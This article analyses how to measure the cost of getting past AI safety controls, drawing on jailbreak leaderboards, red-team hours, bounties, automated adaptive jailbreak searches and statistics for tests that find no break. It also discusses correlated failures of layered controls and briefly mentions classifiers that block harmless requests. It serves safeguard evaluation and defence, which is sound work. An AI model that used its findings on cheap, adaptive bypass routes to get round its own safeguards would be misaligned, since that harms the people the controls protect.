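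The team then tested each attack in up to three rounds in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The first round used 8 harmful requests. If the attack worked on at least half of them, the team tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. An attack that succeeded on at least three quarters of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

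| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

The $58 is what the team spent on the random search against Grok 4.5 divided by the number of jailbreaks the search found. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a figure of $24 for cybersecurity alone. It also says that the $58 attack drew out harmful information in every domain, which is an overstatement because an attack had to be universal in only one domain to count, and none was universal against Grok 4.5 in biology. Expertise made a large difference, as 77% of the red-teamer's attacks on Grok were universal in at least one domain,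 compared with 6% of the random ones.

These prices depend heavily on assumptions about how the attacker works. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests one attack at a time, screens it on 8 requests, and confirms it on about 100 before relying on it. This estimate corrects for jailbreaks that are near-copies of one another. It puts the price of breaking Grok in cybersecurity at $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the screening, compared with $24 by the first method. Of Grok's four broken domains, cybersecurity is the cheapest to break by the first method and the most expensive by the other two.

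The more useful result is the order of the four models, which stayed the same under every method, while the size of the gap varied. The announcement compares $58, a simple average, with $14,000, which comes from a more elaborate calculation. When both figures come from the elaborate calculation, the two strongest models cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok, depending on the domain. For an attacker who doesn't screen, they cost at least 15 to 20 times as much.

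The $14,000 is a lower bound. The team found no universal jailbreak, so it calculated the highest rate of working attacks consistent with that result at 95% confidence, and then what an attacker would spend if attacks worked at that rate. If none of the combinations works, an attacker could spend any amount on the toolkit and still fail. The estimate is the same, $14,200, for every model and domain in which the team found no universal jailbreak, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It therefore reflects how long the team searched, and can't be used to tell which of those controls is strongest.

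It also doesn't limit what an attacker with another method would pay, because the bound covers only fixed attacks built from those 67 pieces. Timm and colleagues expect adaptive attacks to do better against the most robust models. The prices leave out the work of building the toolkit. The team presents them as a fair comparison between models, but not as the absolute price for someone starting from nothing.

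### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how hard a control is to bypass by the working time its own red team needs. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a jailbreak like the second. It also cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the test did not check whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

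Part of the rise comes from comparing two different activities. The expert spent 10 minutes finding and applying a publicly known attack on the earlier model, and 7 hours inventing a new attack on the later one. If the expert had published the new attack, other people could probably have used it within minutes too, until the developer blocked it. The later model was still an improvement, because the attacks already in circulation no longer worked.

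A single pair of models is also weak evidence for a trend. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and the effort required varies even within one model. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reports in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking one model took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

Newer figures show no further rise of that size. But they concern hacking, which developers may defend less heavily than biology, so they can't be compared directly with the 40-fold rise. The Decoder reports that in 2026 AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the testers found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within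 hours.

FAR.AI's $14,000 figure is a poor guide to the cost of other methods. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for both, and six hours of one expert's time costs much less than $14,000. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed its controls in response to AISI's findings before FAR.AI tested the models.

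Counting an expert's hours also leaves out the work done by machines. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how, when a chatbot refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, the red team had an algorithm send it thousands of prompts until it answered.

### Rewards and exploit prices

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge these controls or compare them across models. Strategies, arithmetic operations, dollars of computing and hours of expert time can't easily be converted into one another. Security economists have tried to solve a similar problem by letting a market set the price.

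In 2002 Stuart Schechter proposed rating software by its "cost to break", the least that anyone could expect to spend on finding and exploiting a flaw in it. The seller would measure this by offering a reward for a flaw and raising the reward until someone claimed it. The cost is presumably higher than any reward that goes unclaimed, and the reward that someone finally claims gives the seller a rough upper limit.

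Anthropic's bounties for its Constitutional Classifiers can serve as a measure of what it costs to get past them. In a two-month test of the prototype, 183 people actively took part and nobody claimed the top reward of $15,000. In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of the system online for a week and challenged the public to get past eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. It offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. That May it began a bounty programme with rewards of up to $25,000.

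The later classifiers held up better. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 queries on the version that Cunningham and colleagues recommend for everyday use, and found one high-risk attack. At the original pair's rate of 13 in 695,000, that many queries would have produced three or four such attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards to Limit Offensive AI* that an outside bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. The US government still suspended the model in June 2026 over its vulnerability to jailbreaks, according to Forkast.

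The bounties fit poorly with Schechter's assumption that people attack when the reward covers their costs. A single $15,000 prize works out to $5 an hour for the 3,000 hours people spent on the prototype, and the $55,000 from the public challenge works out to about $15 an hour. Skilled testers can earn much more elsewhere, so many of them must have taken part out of curiosity or for the reputation. We therefore can't infer from the unclaimed $15,000 that a universal jailbreak would cost that much in labour, or from the claimed $20,000 that a criminal could commission one for that price.

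Brokers buy methods of exploiting undisclosed flaws in ordinary software, mostly to resell them to governments, and some publish their prices. In 2019 Zerodium offered up to $2 million for a way to take over an iPhone without any action by its owner. In 2024 Crowdfense, another broker, offered between $5 million and $7 million for ways into iPhones. The increase suggests that phones have become harder to break into, but it may also reflect more buyers or richer ones. A broker's offer also doesn't measure the work needed to find a flaw, since a researcher who finds one by luck in a weekend can ask the same price as a team that worked for a year.

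Jailbreaks have no public market of comparable size. FAR.AI says its figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it.

### One discovery, many users

Even a perfectly measured cost of discovery would apply in full only to the person who makes the discovery. If finding a universal jailbreak costs F dollars, using it costs c dollars, and n people share it, the average cost to each is

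F/n + c

If discovering a jailbreak costs $14,000 and 1,000 people share the cost, each pays $14. Anyone who copies the method from a public forum pays nothing towards its discovery. A discovery cost of $14,000 therefore doesn't put a jailbreak out of a novice's reach.

Whether a method of getting past a control spreads depends on who finds it. Someone planning a single attack has a strong reason to keep it secret, and bears the full cost of finding it. Someone who sells it will charge what buyers can afford and may earn that cost back many times over. Publishing it lets everyone use it but also reveals it to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers who find one lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. A developer should therefore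 estimate both the cost of discovering a method, for attackers who work alone, and the cost of obtaining and using one that already exists.

### Testers are not the attackers

Hired testers often have help that criminals lack. When AISI tested OpenAI's controls on biological misuse, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes and versions of its models without certain guardrails. OpenAI also let the testers read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models, and turned off some controls so that they could study the others separately. An attacker without this help would probably need more hours than AISI did to get the same result.

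Other differences push the estimate the other way. Testers work for a limited time and fee, while a criminal group that expects to steal millions could reasonably spend far more than a bounty pays. Rewards also tend to require a universal jailbreak, while a real attacker may want only one particular answer. However, a criminal risks losing accounts or being arrested, a deterrent that testers don't face.

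People also disagree about what counts as success. Soon after the release of Claude Fable 5, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it. Kovacs reported in the trade publication SecurityWeek that Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had come from another model and the rest contained only general information that was already public. By the researcher's definition, this was a bypass that took very little effort, but Anthropic didn't consider it a bypass.

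### Cheaper attackers

An estimate of what it takes to get past a control goes out of date as AI models do more of the attacking. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Much simpler automation can already draw out individual harmful answers. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to attack three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests and no human expert. A search that revised its prompts using the target's replies succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. Most successes came within the first one or two rounds of revision. Fixed disguises worked on fewer than 0.2% of attempts against the two models on which they were tested.

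These results are consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Franco counted single answers across a much wider range of harms, from misinformation to fraud, many of them outside the areas that Anthropic defends most heavily. The results show that one harmful answer can be very cheap even when a reusable method is expensive, and an attacker who needs only the answer will choose the cheaper option.

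Bypass costs measured at different times are hard to compare if the attacker has changed. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacking model, because the original was no longer the strongest available. Fable 5.1's higher failure rate may come partly from the better attacker. The same improvement would lower the bypass cost of an older model whose controls hadn't changed.

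Developers can automate their searches too. Forkast reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to more than $1.4 million. The search may well have removed many cheap attacks, but a developer's spending on searches does not set a minimum for what an attacker must spend. AISI's testers showed this when they found jailbreaks for the same model within hours.

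## What a test without a break proves

Testers sometimes find no bypass. FAR.AI, for example, found no universal jailbreak in the two strongest models on its leaderboard, so it could give only a lower bound on the cost of one. Such a result can mean that no bypass exists or that the testers missed one. Testers can use statistics to set a limit on how weak the control could be, but the limit holds only for attackers who choose their attacks much as the testers did, which an adaptive attacker has no reason to do.

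### The rule of three

Suppose that every attack has the same unknown chance p of getting past a control, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attacks in a test fail is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

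p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials the bound is 0.1%. If people then make 10 million attempts to misuse the model, the test result is consistent with anything from zero to 10,000 successes. To bring the bound down to one success in 10 million attempts, the testers would need 30 million clean trials.

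Trials are often less independent than they look. Test writers tend to produce prompts in families, by filling in templates or rewording a few originals, and a model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. If 3,000 prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The test is then equivalent to about 880 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%.

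Adaptive testing makes the miscounting much worse. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's reckoning, not 100. If each of the 569,000 bounty queries that failed to produce a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's classifiers counted as a trial, the bound would be about one success in 190,000. That would suggest near-perfect protection, but outside experts broke the same version of the classifiers.

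Counting people makes more sense. None of the 183 active participants in the test of Anthropic's prototype found a universal jailbreak, so the upper bound on each person's chance of finding one is about 1.6%. Among 1,000 similar attackers, up to 16 might succeed.

### Attacks that the test left out

The rule of three applies to attacks from the same source as the tested ones. Suppose one in 100,000 of the attacks a team might try uses an obscure trick that always works. A test of 3,000 attacks has a 97% chance of missing the trick, and the failure rate of 0.001% is well within the bound. But an attacker who learns the trick will use it every time and always succeed. More generally, Kaur points out that a clean result places no limit on the failure rate under a different mix of attacks unless we assume something about how the two mixes are related.

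Kaur tried to measure how different the mixes are by comparing two popular collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real people had sent to chatbots. The test prompts had a textual similarity of about 0.18 to each other and less than 0.06 to the real queries. As Kaur acknowledges, this is only weak evidence about attackers, because most of the real queries were ordinary questions. A proper comparison would need a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. Developers have some real attacks in their own logs, but presumably only the ones they noticed.

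### How good the red team is

Many developers want to know whether a universal jailbreak exists at all, and Bayes' theorem is better suited to that question. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that one exists, and that its red team would find an existing one 60% of the time. The team finds nothing. The chance that a jailbreak exists is now

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 29%

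The 0.4 is the chance that the team misses an existing jailbreak, and the 1 is the chance that it finds nothing when there is nothing to find. The answer depends heavily on both the team's power, meaning its chance of finding a jailbreak that exists, and the developer's starting belief:

| Red team's power | Chance that a jailbreak exists after a clean test, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
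|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 88% |
| 60% | 29% | 78% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

The last column may be more realistic, since the UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

A clean result from a good test is better evidence that any remaining jailbreak is hard to find than that none exists. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the control has an easy jailbreak, which the team would find 90% of the time, and a 25% chance that it has a hard one, which they would find 30% of the time. The team's average power is still 60%, and a clean result still leaves a 29% chance that a jailbreak exists. But the chance of an easy one has fallen from 25% to under 4%, while the chance of a hard one is still 25%.

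A second red team helps if it uses different methods from the first. If two independent teams, each with a 60% chance of finding a jailbreak if one exists, both find nothing, the probability that one exists falls from 50% to 14%. But if both teams know the same methods, the second will probably miss any jailbreak that the first missed.

The 60% was an assumption. One way for a developer to estimate the real figure is to plant known weaknesses, for instance by leaving a gap in a copy of the control without telling the team. Software engineers call this error seeding. If the team finds six of ten planted weaknesses, the best estimate of its power is 60%, but with so few the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. If the odds that a jailbreak existed were even before the test, the probability after a clean result could then be from 11% to 42%. Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find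 than real ones, because somebody had to think of them first.

Kaur recommends a similar check, called a positive control, in which the red team attacks a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says developers routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against them. Even that rate would overstate how often the team would succeed against a target that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

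### Frequent harms and rare ones

Kaur's main contribution is a way to calculate, before a test begins, how much a clean result could show. Compare a bad model, which gives harmful answers at rate p, with an acceptable one, which gives them at half that rate. After n clean trials, the odds that the model is the bad one are multiplied by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of a test as the largest factor by which one result could move these odds within a fixed budget. For a fixed set of prompts, the strongest evidence of safety is a clean result on as many of them as the budget allows. Rescoring or regrouping the answers can't raise the ceiling, because it adds no information about the model.

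AdvBench has 520 prompts. If the harm rate in question is 1%, a clean result reduces the odds of a bad model to 7% of what they were. If the rate is 0.1%, it reduces them only to 77%, and if the rate is 0.01%, to 97%. A clean result is weaker evidence against rarer harms because a bad model would usually have passed as well. Here is how many independent prompts Kaur calculates a test would need:

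| Aim of a clean result | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of a bad model | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give a bad model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right aim depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one needs to aim for the last row of the table.

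Kaur compared these requirements with eight widely used test suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. At a harm rate of 1%, seven of the eight are big enough to give a bad model less than a 5% chance of passing, but none is big enough at 0.1%. At 0.001%, the largest suite would have to be over 140 times as big, and AdvBench over 570 times. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most anyone could feasibly run. Even with that many, a clean result can't halve the odds once the harm rate falls below about one in 72,000. Kaur advises developers who suspect that help with weapons of mass destruction is that rare to stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence, but doesn't claim that it is, since nobody has measured it well.

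The audit is a calculation from each suite's size and an assumed harm rate, so it doesn't measure the quality of the prompts. Two of the eight suites don't measure harmful answers. One measures excessive refusals, and the other is a multiple-choice quiz. Requiring a test to distinguish between harm rates that differ only by a factor of two is also rather strict. Comparing a bad model with one that never gives harmful answers would halve the number of prompts needed to move the odds by a given factor. The conclusion would change little, because the required number would still grow tenfold each time the harm became ten times rarer.

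Kaur also argues, correctly, that for frequent harms a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a bad model would fail about five times on average and an acceptable one between two and three times. One failure therefore also favours the acceptable model, though less strongly than no failures would. By contrast, a single confirmed example is enough to prove that a universal jailbreak exists.

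A test that better separates bad models from acceptable ones can achieve more than a bigger test. Kaur describes a red-team campaign that would break 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones. One such campaign without a break cuts the odds that the model is bad ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would also break 85% of acceptable models, a result without a break cuts the odds by only a third. So a red team's failure to break a model may be weak evidence that the model is acceptable, even if the team breaks most bad models. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to measure than the rate against bad ones, because it requires models that everyone agrees are acceptable.

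Reporting is easier to fix. In nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Without both numbers, an outsider can't apply even the rule of three.

### Forecasting from near misses

A clean test shows that every answer was harmless, but some queries may have come much closer to working than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this extra information. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can draw a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. They call the chance of a harmful answer to a given query its elicitation probability. Their forecast has five steps:

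1. Collect queries of the kind expected after release, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and makes tiny probabilities easier to compare.
3. Rank the scores. Among 1,000 queries, the highest score marks the top 0.1% and the tenth highest marks the top 1%.
4. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
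5. Extend the line to rarer queries. The score at one in a million, converted back into a probability, is the forecast for the worst of a million queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line.

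Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6 and the top 0.1% have at least 10^−4. If the trend follows a straight line, the size of the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries is then 10^−2.7, or 0.2%. For 100,000 queries it is 1.7%, and for a million it is 6.5%. The original test would almost certainly have found no break, even though the forecast is that one of the million queries would work about one time in 15.

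To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. These large errors were mostly for probabilities too small to matter. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

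Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the best query would work more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, but acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. They checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. If attackers invent a new kind of query, its elicitation probabilities may follow a different line, which can't be predicted from the old one.

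Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, provide a cheaper way to carry out the first step for whole answers. Measuring a one-in-100,000 probability by plain sampling takes hundreds of thousands of answers. They instead alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less, take answers from this unsafe version, and correct for the difference. This is called importance sampling:

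estimated probability = average over sampled answers of [ harmful (1 or 0) × chance that the original gives this answer / chance that the unsafe version gives it ]

Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate for the original model is then 50 × 0.0001 / 500, or one in 100,000. In tests on small open models, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to match its results.

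Angell and colleagues also show that testing one answer per question can miss many questions that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful questions to five models without any jailbreak. When each model gave only its default answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully and Olmo-3-7B 0.3%. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each question, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Olmo to 17.9%. The number of samples can also change how models rank. Llama looked at least as safe as Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but less safe after 1,000 answers per question.

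Ordinary rewording had an even larger effect. The team had another model rephrase each question 25 times without trying to disguise it. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance that Llama would give a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the most effective rewording. A developer could test the original wording thousands of times without getting a harmful answer, and the model could still give one to a user who worded the question differently.

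Angell and colleagues' method gives a forecaster the probability of any harmful answer, rather than the probability of one chosen sentence. They tested it on 7,725 reworded questions, using 30% of them to accurately predict the worst cases in the other 70%. That is a far shorter extrapolation than Jones and colleagues attempted. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside tester usually doesn't. They haven't tried it on models that reason before answering or on multi-turn conversations. The method can also miss kinds of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces.

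Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, mix a model with a less safe version of itself in varying proportions, measure how often each mixture complies with a harmful request, and extrapolate to estimate how often the original model would comply. On the small model Qwen 3 4B, the method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling and outperformed importance sampling. They suggest applying it to a whole red-teaming program instead of a single prompt, to estimate how often an adaptive attack succeeds. That estimate would be more useful for judging a control, but it depends on the trend staying regular, which they have shown only for single prompts on one model.

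### Faults that turned up only once

Software engineers have spent longer studying tests that find no faults. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to expose faults. If it runs for a week without finding one, the engineer wants to know how likely the next input is to expose one. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed methods from ecologists, who have a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have yet to catch.

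The simplest of these is the Good–Turing estimator, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁/n

Here n is the number of observations so far and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If we set one observation aside, its kind is missing from the rest only when that kind was seen exactly once. This is true of f₁ of the n observations, so the next observation should be of a new kind about f₁/n of the time. If an ecologist catches 1,000 insects and 30 species appear only once, the next insect has about a 3% chance of belonging to a new species.

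For a fuzzer, the species can be the parts of the program that each input reaches. If two parts have each been reached by only one of ten million inputs, the next input has about a one in five million chance of reaching a new part. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) explains that when no fault has appeared, this is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals one, because a fault would be something new. The limit covers only faults that the fuzzer can reach and recognise.

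A red team could do the same with its partial successes. Suppose it has recorded 200 of them, and 20 techniques appear only once. The next partial success has about a 10% chance of using a technique the team hasn't seen before, so it would be too early to stop. If only one technique appears just once, the chance is about 0.5%, and the team has nearly exhausted what its current methods can find. The rule of three can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the number of trials.

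The computer scientist John Rushby objected in 1992 to any extrapolation from software tests. He argued that engineers can test a bridge at a few points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them, whereas software can behave completely differently on two nearly identical inputs. Böhme replies that the ecologists' estimators don't assume smoothness. Anyone can write a program with a fault so rare that no estimator would account for it, but he argues that typical programs aren't like that. His reply is less convincing for a control under attack, because an attacker is looking for atypical inputs.

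The estimators assume that every observation comes from the same fixed distribution. Many modern fuzzers violate this assumption because they keep any input that reaches new code and build on it, so the chance of finding a particular fault rises during the search. Böhme found in 2018 that the estimators still worked fairly well. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) concluded that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk in adaptive searches. An engineer who trusts them might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety she thinks she already has.

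Corrected estimators have large errors too. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tried several on eight programs. One gave estimates typically about 2,600 times too low, while their own gave estimates typically about 33 times too high. Some researchers believe that the bias fades late in a search, once the number of program parts seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. This is still an open question, which Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*.

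Human red-teamers and attacking models also build on what has worked before. Their chance of success may be higher in the hundredth hour than in the first, and no formula based on the first 99 hours would predict that. A team that has stopped finding new techniques may have found all the weaknesses, or one more idea may lead it to a new series of them.

### Claims that no test can refute

A successful attack proves that a control can fail, but no observation proves that it can't. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, concludes from this asymmetry that a successful attack can refute the claim that a control is sufficient, but nothing can refute the claim that it is necessary. Refuting that claim would require finding a system that is secure without the control, and nobody can observe that a system is secure, because an attack may still succeed later. The philosopher Karl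 Popper held that a theory that no conceivable event could refute is not scientific.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, is mostly concerned that, in practice, controls accumulate. A new attack can justify adding one, but no length of time without attacks can justify removing one. There is also no good way to rank them. He gives the example of someone who follows the standard advice and memorises a different strong password for each of 100 accounts. That person has to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like learning the first 1,362 digits of pi. An AI developer can end up in a similar position with a classifier that blocks harmless requests, because the classifier's supporters can always say that switching it off would lead to disaster.

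One reply is to define security as meeting a written list of goals, which a tester can check. Herley accepts this but points out that it doesn't establish whether a system that misses a goal would come to harm. Another reply is to prove mathematically that an attack is impossible, but every such proof starts from assumptions about attackers. If a developer wrongly assumes that attackers can't do something, a successful attack will reveal the mistake. But nothing will reveal the mistake of assuming they can, and the company will keep paying for an unnecessary control.

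A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) objected that security is a matter of degree, so we can only ask how secure a system is compared with another, and against whom. Herley's paper addresses comparative claims too. The claim that a control improves security is easy to confirm if the people who use it suffer less harm, but if there is no difference, its defenders have several excuses. The control may matter only in an emergency, as lifeboats do when a ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier route for now. Or the attack may be too rare for a difference to show, as when it hits one person in a million each year. Any of these may be true, but if defenders accept all of them in every case, no result could refute their claim.

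*Guarantees in Security* (2024) takes a more optimistic view. It compares claims of security to scientific theories and even mathematical theorems, which improve as people find counterexamples and revise them. The comparison fits red-teaming well, since each jailbreak shows the developer where its claim was wrong. It is less helpful for unnecessary controls, because they produce no counterexamples.

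Herley's partial remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which a control should make a visible difference. His argument also applies only to claims with no time limit. A developer could predict, for example, that a particular red team will need at least ten times as many hours to find a universal jailbreak with a classifier on as with it off. If the team needs about the same time in both cases, the prediction was wrong, and the developer has evidence for removing or replacing the classifier.

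## Whether the protection of several controls multiplies

Companies seldom rely on one control, because a second may stop an attack that the first misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of nuclear plants, which have emergency plans as well as reliable reactors. The basic case for defence in depth is hard to dispute, because no single technique for making AI safe is good enough alone.

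Many people go further and calculate how much protection the layers give together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual arithmetic, which needs three premises:

1. Each control misses only a small share of attacks.
2. An attack succeeds only if every control misses it.
3. The misses are independent, so knowing that one control missed an attack tells us nothing about whether the next one will.

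If the controls fail independently, the shares of attacks they miss multiply. Three controls that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one attack in a thousand.

A developer can estimate each miss rate by testing the controls one at a time, though the rates hold only for attacks like those in the test. The second premise holds by design if every control has the power to block. Independence is harder to establish, and most people who rely on it haven't checked it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that earlier researchers who studied combining controls for language models inferred independence because the controls work in different ways, without measuring it.

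### The effect of correlation

Suppose two controls face the same inputs and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both controls miss exactly the same attacks. Then

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two controls. If each misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × 0.09, which adds 4.5 percentage points, so 5.5% get past both. The second control then catches 45% of the attacks that the first one missed, instead of 90%.

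When controls are strong, even a weak correlation between their misses can greatly increase the share of attacks that get past all of them. Two controls that each miss one attack in 1,000 would both miss one in a million if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.1, they would both miss about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers tested the independence premise in the 1980s. Some aircraft and railway systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, in the hope that the versions won't all make the same mistake. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss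 the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so a shared education at one of them didn't explain the result. Some mistakes were easy to make. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers.

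Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain why programs can fail together even when their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. In a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985, two separately written programs fail independently on any given input, but over all inputs

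chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than multiplication predicts.

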